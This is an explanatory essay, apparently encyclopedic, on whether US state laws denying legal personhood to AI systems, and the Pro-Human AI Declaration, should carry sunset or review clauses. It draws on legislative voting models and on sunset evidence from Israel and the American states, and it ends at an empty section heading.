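# Sunset clauses and periodic review for laws that put humans above AI

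## Human-primacy rules in law and the proposal to give them an end date

A human-primacy rule is a law or declaration that reserves control, legal personhood or political standing for humans rather than AI systems. Legal personhood is the capacity to hold legal rights and duties, which allows an entity to own property, sign contracts and be sued. Companies have it too, so a legal person need not be conscious or alive. Since 2022, four US states have passed laws denying legal personhood to AI systems, and in 2026 a campaign group demanded the same in a declaration of principles.

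None of the four laws has an end date. A sunset clause would end a law on a set date unless the legislature acted to renew it. A review clause is milder. It requires officials or legislators to examine a law by a set date, but the law stays in force whatever they find. The argument for adding either clause to these laws starts from uncertainty. Experts disagree about whether there could be a digital mind, meaning a computer system with experiences or interests of its own, and a legislature that writes a rule about AI today writes it partly for systems that nobody has built yet.

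### The exclusion laws

An exclusion law is a statute that bars AI systems from legal personhood or declares them non-conscious. Idaho passed the first. The Idaho Legislature's *House Bill No. 720* (2022) provides that "environmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, and inanimate objects shall not be granted personhood". It also preserves the status of the municipalities, corporations and other bodies that Idaho already treated as legal persons. The bill defines neither artificial intelligence nor personhood. The legislature's record shows that the governor signed it on 31 March 2022, which was eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. AI was almost an afterthought. *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026), a guest commentary on the bills published by AI Frontiers, reports that public discussion at the time centred on opposition to environmentalism and animal rights.

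The North Dakota Legislative Assembly followed in 2023 with *House Bill No. 1361*. An earlier draft was a literal human-primacy rule that made an individual's rights "superior and not equal" to AI systems, animals, corporations and government bodies. Lawmakers dropped that language, and the version they passed only changes the state code's definition of "person" to exclude artificial intelligence, environmental elements, animals and inanimate objects.

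Utah's version, the Utah Legislature's *Legal Personhood* (2024), is the most thorough. It bars governmental entities from granting legal personhood to, or recognising it in, eleven categories of thing, including artificial intelligence and weather. The ban applies to courts, local councils, rule-making agencies and the Legislature itself. It covers the rights and obligations of individuals and of persons other than individuals, so AI systems can be given neither a human-like status nor a company-like one. Liebman (2026), in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, describes the Idaho and Utah statutes as precluding courts, agencies and lawmakers from recognising nonhuman persons, and expects more such laws as campaigns for nonhuman rights continue. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal-rights group, has sued over Utah's law, arguing that the legislature unconstitutionally dictated legal conclusions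 to the courts.

Tennessee's original bill would have excluded AI systems, software and every type of machine from the terms "person," "life" and "natural person," according to the Tennessee House GOP's *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026). In April 2026, the Senate narrowed the exclusion to "person" alone (LegiList, *SB 837*, 2025), and the bill became Public Chapter 781 on 28 April (FastDemocracy, *HB 849*, 2025).

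All four laws deal with legal status, and none mentions consciousness. Bills in Ohio, Missouri and Wisconsin would declare AI systems "non-sentient entities" and bar them from marrying, owning property or holding corporate office, among other things.

AI Frontiers counted bills in twelve states and four enacted laws as of 1 September 2026. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a summary of a longer report on the bills, gives the same totals and adds that many of the bills share nearly identical text and met almost no organised opposition. Later news reports describe more bills but no new law. *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026) reports that Representative Adrielle Camuel, a Democrat, announced a bill in September that would deny AI personhood and also stop defendants from using AI to avoid criminal liability. Ohio's lawmakers will probably pass no AI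 regulation before their December deadline, according to *Ohio likely won’t pass AI regulations before year ends* (Trau, 2026). That would leave House Bill 469, the best known of the exclusion bills, unpassed.

### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

A human-primacy rule can also be a public statement with no legal force. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), datelined New Orleans, 26–28 January, sets out 33 principles under five headings, and its signatories agree with "the spirit" of them. It comes from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI.

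The principle headed "No AI Personhood" has no exceptions and no time limit. Under it, AI systems must not receive legal personhood, and developers should not design systems "such that they deserve personhood". The second requirement implies that a machine could in principle deserve to be a person, a possibility the state laws do not address. Another principle is headed "Human Control Is Non-Negotiable".

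The declaration would prohibit the development of superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human abilities) "until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably", and until there is strong public support. This is an exit condition, meaning a stated fact or finding, rather than a date, that ends a rule or opens it to review. The declaration also contains a ban that has no exit condition.

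It also contains a principle headed "Avoid Societal Lock-In", under which AI development must not severely limit humanity's future options. The principle does not directly address legislation, and a permanent bar on AI personhood is arguably consistent with it, since keeping AI systems out of power is one way to keep human options open. But the principle also gives some reason to ask how a later generation would revise the bar if it turned out to be a mistake.

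### Terms for how laws end and how legislatures renew them

Utah passed a law with a sunset clause in the same session as its exclusion law. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2024) created a state office for AI policy and a program in which companies can test AI products under relaxed rules. Both laws took effect on 1 May 2024. The chapter on the office and the testing program had a repeal date of 1 May 2025, but the exclusion law had no repeal date.

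Tennessee came close to adopting a review clause in 2026. An act from May, recorded in FastDemocracy's *SB 1493*, orders a study of artificial intelligence and a report to the governor and both speakers by 31 January 2027. If the legislature had directed that study at the state's exclusion law, the act would have contained a review clause, which requires a report by a fixed date but leaves the law in force whatever the report recommends.

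The harm a missed deadline could do depends on the fallback, which is the legal position that applies if a law lapses. If Idaho's statute lapsed, no AI system would become a person, because US law does not treat any AI system as one now. The question would return to the courts, where judges in a common-law system can develop the law case by case. According to AI Frontiers, the main effect of the exclusion laws is to stop them from doing so. By contrast, if a superintelligence ban lapsed, companies could lawfully build superintelligence.

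Entrenchment means making a rule harder to change than ordinary law. An amendment to the US Constitution, for example, normally needs the approval of two-thirds of both houses of Congress and then three-quarters of the states. The exclusion laws have no such protection. Utah's text names the Legislature among the bodies that may not recognise AI persons, but one legislature cannot bind the next by ordinary statute, so a later one could repeal the chapter. Critics who call these laws permanent mean that they have no expiry date and that nobody is required to review them.

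The last two terms describe what happens when a renewal date arrives. Reconsideration is a renewal decision in which legislators gather new evidence, debate alternatives and could reach a different outcome. Default renewal is the extension of an expiring law without any of that. Suppose Idaho's law were to expire in 2032. It would be reconsidered if a committee heard from neuroscientists and liability lawyers, compared the existing bar with a narrower one and was open to voting for either. If the committee just changed "2032" to "2042" in a bill full of similar routine changes, that would be default renewal.

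Real cases are harder to sort into reconsideration and simple renewal. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Revisions* (2025) kept the state's AI office in place by moving the repeal date to 1 July 2027, and left the substance of the chapter unchanged. In the same session, the state narrowed the 2024 act's consumer disclosure duties, according to Gluck's *Overview of Utah’s 2025 Enacted AI Legislation* (2025). But those duties were in a different chapter of the code, to which the 2024 act had given no end date, so lawmakers were not revising the part that was due to expire.

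### A permanent rule

Supporters of a lasting bar give several reasons for it. Whether new facts could ever affect those reasons matters for a sunset clause.

One reason is accountability. Ehrett's *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood* (2026), a report for the Institute for Family Studies, describes two ways AI personhood could come about. Courts might treat a chatbot's output as the speech of the company that runs it. Companies already have free-speech rights, so the company could invoke the First Amendment when the chatbot does harm. Character.AI, a chatbot company, tried this defence when the parents of a teenager who had killed himself sued it, and the judge declined to accept it at that stage. Alternatively, courts might treat the AI system as a person in its own right, as litigators have sought to do for chimpanzees. Someone would then have to work out what punishing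 it would involve, and whether the defendant is the chatbot or the underlying model, which runs across many data centres. Ehrett expects either route to make the developer harder to hold responsible.

Another reason for the bans is that AI personhood could shift power to AI developers or to the AI systems themselves. Ehrett argues that AI "persons" could not exist apart from their developers' hardware, so the developers would become their guardians and speak for them in politics. AI Frontiers opposes the bans but warns that AI systems able to own property and control companies might accumulate wealth and influence at everyone else's expense. It adds that a single company could create a very large number of digital voters, because software is easy to copy.

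Sponsors of these bills also appeal to human dignity. Michele Reneau, Tennessee's House sponsor, spoke of "inalienable rights that belong to humans", and her Senate counterpart, Mark Pody, said the state should draw a line between man-made systems and "God-created life" while AI is still at an early stage. Thaddeus Claggett, who sponsored Ohio's bill, appeals to the doctrine that only humans bear the image of God and holds that AI systems will "forever and always be non-sentient". Ehrett worries that if machines can earn personhood by cognitive performance, people with intellectual disabilities may come to look like lesser persons. Legislators sometimes define the boundary in biological terms as well. *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, an article on the California Law Review's site that draws on legislative history and conversations with state representatives, found that states use genetics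 as their measure of personhood.

Evidence could change the argument about accountability. A trial might show, for instance, whether an AI agent with its own assets pays for damage more reliably than its developer does. The argument about power also depends on what AI systems turn out to do. No evidence of this kind could change the argument from dignity as its supporters state it. If personhood belongs to human beings because of what human beings are, no experiment on a machine is relevant, and a scheduled review would reopen a question that those supporters regard as closed.

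Opponents of a fixed end date also have a practical objection. Ehrett points out that legal rights for AI would have far more capital behind them than legal rights for chimpanzees ever had, and with a renewal date, well-funded lobbyists would know years ahead when to press their case. Ehrett also thinks that people learn from the law, and the lesson is presumably weaker when a rule has an expiry date. Opposing an end date does not mean supporting every exclusion bill. Ehrett calls Ohio's "directionally sound" but finds its definition of AI so wide that it would cover calculators. Ehrett also dislikes its clause on consciousness, arguing that nobody sees a need to legislate that hammers are not persons, so formally denying that AI is conscious makes the idea sound plausible.

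### No general rule yet

Others think legislatures should leave the general question alone for now. AI Frontiers makes this case with later systems in mind, and thinks legal personhood is probably not warranted for today's large language models. It argues that an AI agent with its own goals would need money or computing power to pursue them, so the threat of losing either could give it a reason to obey the law, even if it felt nothing. The researchers Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein have similarly argued that letting advanced AI systems own property and make contracts could help hold them legally accountable. Nobody knows whether that would work. AI Frontiers proposes small trials and committees to study it, and notes that the enacted laws leave room for one kind of trial because they do not address whether non-persons can run a corporation.

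It favors addressing the specific fears with specific bans, such as laws against AI–human marriage, AI voting or AI access to bank accounts. It would keep consciousness out of statutes, since a legislature cannot settle a scientific dispute by passing a law.

Researchers who interviewed 29 experts on the governance of digital minds between February and April 2026 heard similar views. All 27 who discussed the exclusion bills had concerns about them, although they generally agreed that current AI systems should not have rights. Almost all the interviewees opposed legislating on digital minds at this point; a few had mixed views, and one supported some kind of legislation. Many also doubted that the current bills would have much effect. The researchers chose people whose work suggested they would have useful views on the subject, so the result is weak evidence of what lawyers or voters in general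 think. The interviewees disagreed about whether early rules will set a path that later lawmakers find hard to leave, or whether larger historical forces will outweigh whatever states enact in the 2020s. The value of an end date partly depends on the answer, since a sunset clause may be very useful in the first case but is hardly worth the trouble in the second.

If a state waits to legislate on AI personhood, its courts will decide the question if a case ever reaches them, as Idaho's would if its statute lapsed. People who distrust judges on this question will not see waiting as neutral. An end date answers the objection that laws are difficult to undo, but not the objections that a law is too broad or that it is odd for a legislature to rule on consciousness, even temporarily.

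### A rule with an end date

Tony Rost, executive director of The Harder Problem, proposed the middle course in *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*, published in The Regulatory Review in June 2026. Rost does not think AI consciousness is likely soon, and concedes that no current system is a strong candidate under any leading theory. When 582 AI researchers were asked how likely it is that AI will have any kind of "inner experience" ten years from now, their median answer was 25 to 30 percent. Rost objects that a bill calling AI non-conscious has the same wording whether it is right or wrong, and includes no means of correction.

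Rost also fears that officials will read the laws too broadly, and cites gun research as an example. In 1996 Congress barred the Centers for Disease Control from spending money to "advocate or promote gun control". This did not ban research, but by Rost's figures research funding fell by 96 percent and stayed low for 24 years. Rost admits that the exclusion bills work differently and do not restrict research funds. The example shows that a law can discourage research without banning it, but is little help in judging how likely that is here.

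The remedy has a stronger and a weaker form. Oklahoma's bill, which the state's House passed by a very wide margin in March 2026, could have included a ten-year sunset. The bar on AI personhood would apply from the first day, which meets the sponsor's concern that companies would otherwise shift "accidents onto the AI". After ten years, the legislature would have to reauthorise the bar or let it end. Rost's models are the PATRIOT Act and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, two US surveillance laws with provisions that Congress has had to renew. If the four enacted laws had the same clause, they would expire between 2032 and 2036.

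At a minimum, Rost suggests that the prohibition enter mandatory legislative review if a body such as the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, publishes an assessment finding that the scientific understanding of AI cognitive states has materially changed. Rost cites the United Kingdom's standing committee on animal sentience, which advises on policy as the science develops, and contrasts it with legislating which species qualify. The contrast is overstated, because the British act lists the groups of animals it covers, though ministers can add to the list.

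Rost reports that none of the laws and bills surveyed, which come from nine or more states, has a sunset clause or a mechanism for scientific review. The texts of the four enacted laws support this. Idaho's has only a start date, and *Idaho Legislation*, by Blomquist, Long and Gladd, reproduces text from the state code that shows no amendment since 2022. North Dakota's consists of a definition and an emergency clause, which brings a law into force early. Tennessee's is a single definition. Utah keeps repeal dates in a separate title of its code, so one would not appear in the chapter itself, but the bill behind the chapter, the Utah Legislature's *H.B. 249* (2024), ended as introduced with a start date and added nothing to that title. Rost wrongly lists Tennessee's bill as pending, when it had been law since April.

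Rost does not explain why the period should be ten years rather than five or twenty, or specify what the legislature must do in a review or what majority it would need to renew. The trigger depends on someone commissioning the right assessment, and the National Academies mostly study what sponsors ask them to study. Officials are unlikely to request an assessment if they come to treat the matter as settled, as Rost fears. The trigger also suits the bills better than the enacted laws. A finding about AI cognitive states would bear directly on the Ohio bill's declaration that AI systems are non-sentient. But Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have legislated only on personhood, which companies hold without having cognitive states. A legislature reviewing those statutes would need evidence about liability and economic power at least as much as evidence about minds.

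## How an end date changes the vote on a law

Under the ten-year sunset that Rost proposed in The Regulatory Review, an exclusion law would end if the legislature did nothing, whereas a permanent law would continue. The legal scholar Jacob Gersen (2007), in *Temporary Legislation*, describes this default as the only formal difference between the two kinds of law. He argues that it matters a great deal because legislatures find it so hard to pass anything.

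To end a permanent law, its opponents must get a repeal bill through both chambers and past the governor or president. If the law has an end date, its supporters must get a renewal bill through the same steps to keep it. Members of the first US Congress argued about this when they debated an end date for a law on import duties. Elbridge Gerry warned that without one, the president or a single house could block a repeal. James Madison's proposal to include an end date won.

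An end date also changes how a committee chair's control of the agenda affects a law. A chair can usually kill a repeal bill by never scheduling it. If the chair never schedules a renewal bill, the law expires, so a chair who wants to keep the law has to make time for the bill. According to a figure Gersen cites, expiring statutes significantly constrained the agendas of about 56 percent of congressional committee chairs in 1992. A legislature that sets an end date takes some control over its successors' time, but it also gives them a chance to rewrite the law.

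### A chamber of 100

Suppose a chamber has 100 members and a bill needs 51 votes to pass. In this chamber, 45 members favour a human-primacy rule, 30 oppose it and 25 are indifferent. The indifferent members will not vote for repeal or renewal unless someone gives them a reason.

| | Permanent rule | Rule with an end date |
|---|---|---|
| Bill that someone must pass | Repeal | Renewal |
| Who needs it | 30 opponents | 45 supporters |
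| Indifferent members they must win over | 21 of 25 | 6 of 25 |
| Result if no bill passes | Rule continues | Rule ends |

Each member has the same opinion of the rule in both columns. If the indifferent members do nothing, a permanent rule stays in force, which helps its supporters, but a rule with an end date lapses, which helps its opponents. The US ban on certain assault weapons ended this way in 2004, after ten years, without its opponents having to pass a repeal. Gersen notes that some members had proposed making the ban permanent, but Congress let it lapse.

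The end date affects the outcome only when neither side has 51 votes. Oklahoma's House passed its exclusion bill by 94 votes to 2, according to Rost. With that much support, an end date would make no difference unless dozens of members changed their minds or lost their seats. The voting rule also matters. If a bill needed only a majority of those voting, and the indifferent members stayed away, the supporters would win renewal by 45 to 30 as long as they could get the vote scheduled.

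An end date also shifts the burden of persuasion to the law's supporters, who must give indifferent members a reason to vote for renewal. But they need only six of these members, and the reason can be unrelated to the rule.

### Renewal without a debate on the merits

One way to find the six votes is to put the renewal into a bill that must pass. Suppose the supporters add a line to the annual budget that postpones the rule's expiry date. All 25 indifferent members want a budget, so the bill starts with 70 votes. Most opponents will probably vote for it too. An opponent who would gain 2 points if the rule ended but lose 10 from a government shutdown does better by supporting the budget. The opponents could propose an amendment to delete the line, but they have 30 votes and need 51, so they would have to find 21 more, just as they would if the rule were permanent.

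The supporters can also ask for a short extension. They tell six indifferent members that the legislature needs another six months to study the question. A member with no view on the rule has little reason to refuse, since refusing would settle the matter now. Any debate is about whether the legislature is ready to decide, so the supporters can repeat the request every six months indefinitely. Utah did the same thing, for a longer period, when it extended its AI office.

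Congress has combined the two methods for the National Flood Insurance Program, which provides federally backed cover for homes and small businesses. The Congressional Research Service (2026) counted 35 short-term renewals between the end of the 2017 budget year and March 2026. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Congress Again Defers on Reforming Flood Insurance Program* (2019) described the December 2018 renewal as the tenth without changes since September 2017, although the program was $20 billion in debt and had well-known problems. The 34th renewal was part of the law that reopened the government in November 2025. The renewal ran until 30 January 2026, the day the spending measure expired, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *NFIP reauthorization included in spending bill* (2025).

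A law that shares a deadline with the budget can lapse because of an unrelated dispute. When Congress failed to agree on spending in autumn 2025, federal flood insurance lapsed too. Insurance Business' *Congress renews NFIP, faces reform calls* reports that the 40-day lapse delayed home sales and new policies, and quotes Representative Troy Carter's objection to tying these extensions to government funding. Supporters who attach a human-primacy rule to a budget avoid a debate about it, but expose the rule to the same risk.

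Congress often has a chance to attach a renewal to another bill. Picon (2026), in *Senate releases stopgap with disaster, environment funds*, reported that a temporary spending bill released in August would also extend environmental programs. The House "easily cleared" a stopgap on 1 September, according to Roll Call's *Funding extension clears House, avoiding shutdown threat* (2026), but it provides money only until 11 December, so Congress will soon need another one. State legislatures, which pass the exclusion laws, may have less room for this tactic because most state constitutions restrict a bill to one subject.

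### What the fallback does to the vote

In the chamber of 100, suppose every member expects a lapse to do 10 points of harm, while the opponents think the rule itself does 3. The opponents would then vote to renew a rule they dislike, and renewal would pass 100 to 0. The result would show only that nobody wanted a lapse. Flood insurance comes close to this. Before the 2025 lapse, Claims Journal (2025) reported an estimate that a lapse would affect about 1,300 property sales a day.

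If indifferent members lose nothing when a law lapses, they have no reason to spend time renewing it. The law's supporters must offer them something in return for their votes or attach the renewal to another bill. Otherwise the law ends, perhaps without anyone having decided that it should.

The fallback also affects the terms of a renewal, because whoever drafts the bill can use the threat of a lapse. Suppose a voter wants a school budget of 100 and dislikes overspending as much as underspending. If rejecting the proposal means a budget of zero, this voter will accept anything up to 200. If it means a budget of 95, the voter will accept no more than 105. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal (2017) tested this idea on Oregon school budget votes in *The twilight of the setter?*. Before 1987, the fallback there was often zero or very low. From 1987 to 1990, it was at least the previous year's spending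 in dollar terms. Corcoran and colleagues found that the change sharply limited officials' ability to win approval for relatively large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback.

A ban on superintelligence could give its drafters similar power. Legislators who feared what companies would build if the ban lapsed might accept a renewal bill that also restricted much weaker systems.

An exclusion law is different, because AI systems would still have no legal personhood if it lapsed. The indifferent members could safely ignore the renewal bill, so a legislature might let the law lapse through inattention. It would not lose much, since it could pass the law again later.

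Letting the ban lapse may be less harmless by the time of the vote. AI Frontiers notes that US law has not settled whether an AI system is a product, a service or something else. If a court were hearing an AI system's claim to own property when the ban lapsed in its tenth year, the judge would be freer to accept the claim. Politicians may also worry about appearances, because a campaign advertisement could easily describe letting the ban expire as a vote for AI rights, even if its expiry had no legal effect.

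The laws of Idaho, North Dakota and Utah also cover animals and parts of the natural environment. Rost reports that voters in Everett, Washington, gave the Snohomish River legal rights in November 2024, and that a state representative responded with a bill to deny legal status to many kinds of nonhuman entity. Legislators who worry about lawsuits on behalf of rivers would have a reason to keep a law like Idaho's from lapsing. Six of them could supply the missing votes in the example, and the bar on AI personhood would continue even if nobody had discussed AI.

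### Gersen's theory of temporary laws

Gersen separates the cost of passing a law from the cost of defending it afterwards. A temporary law needs at least two rounds of passage if it is to last, but the first is usually cheaper because opponents have less to fear. Leaving aside the cost of defence, a temporary law is cheaper for its supporters when

A + δᵏR < P

where A is the cost of passing it the first time, R is the cost of renewing it after k years, P is the cost of passing a permanent law, and δ is the weight that legislators give to a cost one year away. Suppose that A and R are 6, P is 10 and δ is 0.95. A ten-year law costs about 9.6 in today's terms, slightly less than the permanent law. A three-year law costs about 11.1. Gersen concludes that neither form is always cheaper, although very short laws probably cost more to pass. The cost of defending a law also depends on its length.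 Opponents of a three-year law can simply wait for it to expire, while opponents of a ten-year law will at first treat it much like a permanent one.

He expects temporary laws to improve decisions in three ways. Legislators can use new evidence to correct mistakes. Public fear of a new risk has time to fade. And lobbyists who know they will meet the same legislators again have more reason to be truthful. He therefore recommends temporary laws for new and poorly understood risks. But evidence can correct only mistakes of fact, so it would not settle the argument from human dignity.

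The end date can distort the evidence. People may rush to use a temporary tax break, or avoid expensive changes to comply with a rule they expect to end soon. *The pivotal politics of temporary legislation* (2015) treats expectations of renewal as central to predicting these effects. Gersen thinks temporary laws work better when the evidence comes from outside sources, such as scientific research. Research on consciousness could continue under an exclusion law. Evidence about whether AI systems with their own assets pay for the damage they cause would be harder to get, because the law forbids the arrangement researchers need to study.

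Gersen is less optimistic about the politics. Temporary laws give the legislature more power over government agencies, which must keep returning to it for authority, but they expose today's majority to a hostile majority later. They may also be within reach of small interest groups that lack the resources to obtain permanent ones. Legislators may examine a law less carefully because it is temporary, and may ignore evidence when it arrives. Congress renewed a tax credit for hiring certain workers, and later made it permanent, despite extensive evidence that it had little or no effect on hiring.

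Research on Israel's parliament supports the warning about scrutiny. *The Legisprudential and Political Functions of Temporary Legislation* (Bar-Siman-Tov and Harari-Heit, 2019) found that government bills with sunset clauses passed at a significantly higher rate than government bills in general. The difference may partly reflect the kinds of bill that get an end date, but the study also found cases where the government used temporary laws to overcome opposition and avoid scrutiny. An end date makes an exclusion bill more moderate, but it might also help the bill pass in a state that would have rejected a permanent one.

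### Whether to expect reconsideration

The US Constitution limits army funding to two years at a time. Alexander Hamilton argued in 1787 that this limit would oblige Congress "to deliberate upon the propriety of keeping a military force on foot" and give the opposition a regular occasion to warn the public. Adler and Walker (2019), in *Delegation and Time*, similarly argue for renewing the powers of federal agencies more regularly, so that Congress engages more often with what those agencies do.

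Dziuda and Loeper (2010), in *Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo*, give a mathematical argument. In their basic model, two players repeatedly choose between two policies, and their preferences change from one period to the next. Changing the policy requires both players to agree, and whatever they choose stays in force until they agree to change it again. A player who would accept a ban on AI personhood this year might oppose it anyway, for fear that the other player will block its repeal. Let θ be the strength of a player's preference for the ban in a given period. The player votes for the ban only if θ exceeds a threshold c, given by

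c(t+1) = δ · E[(c(t) − θ) · D]

Here t is the number of periods remaining, δ is the weight given to the next period, E is an average over possible preferences, and D is 1 if the players would vote differently and 0 if they would vote the same way. In the last period c is zero, so players vote on the merits. In earlier periods, the threshold depends on the disputes they expect to have later. Players with very similar preferences can vote like bitter rivals, and very patient players can reach complete gridlock. An automatic sunset fixes the fallback in every period, so today's vote no longer affects anyone's bargaining position tomorrow. Dziuda and Loeper show that this improves overall welfare under fairly mild conditions.

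The model describes a vote on a single issue, so players cannot attach a renewal to a budget. Its sunset also takes effect every period, whereas Rost's would take effect once a decade. The model gives good reason to think that an end date can make legislators more flexible, but not that they will study new evidence.

In *Lasting Legislation*, the legal scholar Rebecca Kysar (2011) doubts that end dates lead to better-informed votes. She points out that legislators can correct a law without an end date, as Congress did in 2008 when it removed a statutory ban on travel to the United States by foreigners with HIV. The ban had become law in 1993, however, so the correction took 15 years. Kysar argues that when an expiring law does get close attention, the cause may be lobbying instead of new information. Interest groups return at each deadline, and politicians benefit from the contributions and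 votes they offer. She also doubts that legislators can choose the right date, because they would need to know years ahead when the law will start to do more harm than good.

Fagan and Faure (2012), in *The Role of Lawmakers, Lobbyists, and Scholars in the Normative Evaluation*, reply that Kysar's case is compelling for tax law but applied too broadly. Tax breaks benefit identifiable businesses, which therefore have a reason to lobby for renewal. Few businesses earn money from an exclusion law, so such lobbying may be weaker. But *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* reports that the bills have had little input from experts on AI or consciousness. If that continued, a renewal vote might attract neither lobbyists nor anyone with new evidence.

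Kysar also considers whether a sunset could work as a "penalty default", a term from contract law for a fallback unpleasant enough to make people settle a matter themselves. The threat of a bad outcome might push legislators to act, but it would not make them reconsider the law, because they could remove the threat much faster by changing the date.

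## How often temporary laws lapse, and how often they are reconsidered

Kysar objected that legislators can simply move an expiry date. Researchers have counted how often they do, mostly in Israel's parliament and in the American states. Whether a law ends doesn't show whether anyone reconsidered it, because a legislature can let a law lapse without thinking about it, or study it carefully and keep it. In Israel, most of the temporary laws that researchers examined closely had ended, but few had any procedure for finding out whether they worked. In Texas, most agencies survive their expiry dates, but legislators often change the agencies in the process.

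### Temporary laws in Israel

The Knesset, Israel's parliament, puts the words "temporary provision" in the titles of most laws that have an end date, which makes them easy to count. Ittai Bar-Siman-Tov, a legal scholar at Bar-Ilan University, counted them for *Temporary legislation, better regulation, and experimentalist governance* (2018). Temporary laws made up 3.49 percent of the laws passed by the first Knesset and 15.41 percent of those passed by the nineteenth (2013 to 2015), according to his summary, *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation*.

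*שעתן היפה של הוראות השעה?* (Bar-Siman-Tov and Harari-Heit, 2019), a longer article in Hebrew, continues the count to June 2018. Its figures add up to 607 temporary laws since 1949, with more in the last nine years of that period than in the first forty. The true number is somewhat higher, because a few temporary laws are not labeled as such. *The political turmoil*, a report by the Israeli news site Shomrim, gives a similar share for the Knesset of 2015 to 2019, about 16 percent of 625 laws.

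Bar-Siman-Tov and Harari-Heit looked closely at 68 temporary laws, which they do not present as a representative sample. By March 2016, 53 had ended and 15 were still in force. The laws had lasted five years on average, though a few very old ones raise that figure. Among the 46 laws that set a clear date or number of years, the first term averaged only a year and eight months, so many laws stayed in force past their first deadline.

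The Knesset extended 30 of the 68 laws at least once, and extended 20 of those 30 again. A law that had already been extended was therefore more likely to be extended than one facing its first deadline. This may only mean that popular laws keep getting extended. But if the pattern holds elsewhere, an exclusion law would be most likely to end at its first renewal date.

The high expiry rate also reflects what the laws were for. Ten of the 68 dealt with a single event, such as one election or the celebrations of Israel's tenth anniversary. Another 27 responded to an emergency or some other problem that legislators expected to be temporary. An exclusion law deals with a lasting question, so these laws are a poor guide to how likely it is to lapse. The end of a temporary law also didn't always end the policy, since the Knesset sometimes replaced the law with a permanent one.

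At the other extreme, a 1964 law on registering public housing was still temporary 54 years later, because the Knesset kept updating the date in one of the law's definitions. The same happened with security laws. In 2003 the Knesset passed a one-year law restricting family unification with Palestinians, and it was still in force in 2018.

Sources even disagreed about which laws had lapsed. Of the 68 laws, the Knesset's own database listed 23 as in force and a commercial database listed 18, while the researchers found only 15. Part of the confusion arose because expired laws stay on the statute book. In 2011 Moshe Gafni, a member of the Knesset, accused finance officials of wanting to keep an expired pay cut there for use in a later year. Ministers could then tell the press that they had voted only to extend a date, not to cut anyone's pay.

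### What the Knesset knew when it renewed a law

Of the 68 laws, 59 had no provision for evaluating their effects. The Knesset had passed 12 of the 68 expressly as experiments, and only half of those provided for any evaluation. Most of the evaluation clauses required little more than a periodic report. Only 11 laws set out a procedure for extension, and most of these let the government extend the law with the approval of one committee or a single vote of the full chamber.

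A trial of voluntary national service for young men shows what can go wrong. The law passed in 2001 as an experiment but had no test of success. Three years later, the government called the program successful but asked to keep it temporary. The welfare ministry's lawyer said the government wanted to keep checking the cost. A finance official said it was too early to call the program a success, because the evaluation had measured only the participants' satisfaction and too many of them dropped out. The committee's legal adviser complained that the government could extend the trial a year at a time forever. The committee's chair accused the finance ministry of inventing a criterion after the fact, but the committee agreed to the extension. A permanent law replaced the trial two years later.

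If an exclusion law does not state what evidence would count against it, its supporters could likewise accept any finding about AI systems and still ask for more time.

Good evaluation rules may not be enough either. In 2013 the Knesset passed a law regulating the book market as a three-year experiment. The law created an advisory committee, required annual reports on prices, competition and literary variety, and required the minister to consult several officials before extending it. Bar-Siman-Tov and Harari-Heit treat it as a model of drafting. But a new culture minister, Miri Regev, opposed the law. The advisory committee delivered its first report after about ten months and warned against drawing conclusions from such a short period. Regev then appointed a second committee, which recommended completing the trial with some changes, but she had the law repealed before the trial ended. The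 Knesset committee that debated the repeal received the second committee's report an hour before it met, and only because an opposition member had pressed for it.

As a committee chair in 2013, Regev had herself protested that the government was making the Knesset a "rubber stamp" by bringing her a law on drunkenness just before it expired.

Bar-Siman-Tov concludes that the Israeli evidence challenges the supposed link between temporary laws and better regulation. But that evidence comes mostly from the texts of the laws and from selected debates, so it does not show how often a renewal involved serious study. Permanent laws may get even less attention than temporary ones.

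### Sunset review in the American states

American states mostly use end dates for government agencies and licensing boards. Colorado passed the first state sunset law in 1976. By 2014, only three states had never had a sunset law and five had repealed theirs, according to *Sunset Legislation in the States* (Baugus and Bose, 2015), a study from the Mercatus Center at George Mason University.

These laws usually combine an end date with a duty to review. Every four to twelve years, legislative staff or state auditors examine the agency before its end date. They interview board members and people in the profession, attend meetings, and read financial audits and complaint records. A review can take several thousand hours of work.

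None of these sunset procedures would automatically apply to an exclusion law, because a law that changes the definition of "person" doesn't create an agency to review. In a 2010 classification, Baugus and Bose list Tennessee among the states that review every agency created by statute, and Utah among those that review selected ones. Idaho sometimes attaches end dates to individual laws, and North Dakota has never had a general sunset law.

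Baugus and Bose collected the results of 505 reviews in 11 states. The table sets them beside the Israeli figures.

| | Cases | Ended | Continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israeli temporary laws, by March 2016 | 68 | 53 (78%) | 15 |
| State sunset reviews, 11 states, 2005–2014 | 505 | 104 (21%) | 401 |
| The same reviews without Ohio | 231 | 25 (11%) | 206 |
| Texas alone, 2006–2013 | 79 | 14 (18%) | 65 |

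Ohio raises the overall rate because it reviews large numbers of small boards and ad hoc committees. Four of the 11 states ended none of the bodies they reviewed.

The gap between Israel and the states is smaller than it looks. The Israeli figure is the share of laws that had ended by a certain date, after any number of extensions, while the American figure is the share of reviews that ended whatever was under review. If a board has an 11 percent chance of ending at each review, it has a 44 percent chance of ending by its fifth.

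These counts leave out what happens to the agencies that survive. Baugus and Bose looked at 15 review reports, a sample they call unscientific. Legislators abolished two of the bodies, postponed a decision on one and renewed the other 12. Seven of the 12 renewals came with significant changes or recommendations. Maryland, for example, kept regulating electrolysis, a form of hair removal, but found that the profession had too few licensees to support its own board. The state abolished the board and gave its work to a committee under the nursing board.

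### How Texas reviews an agency

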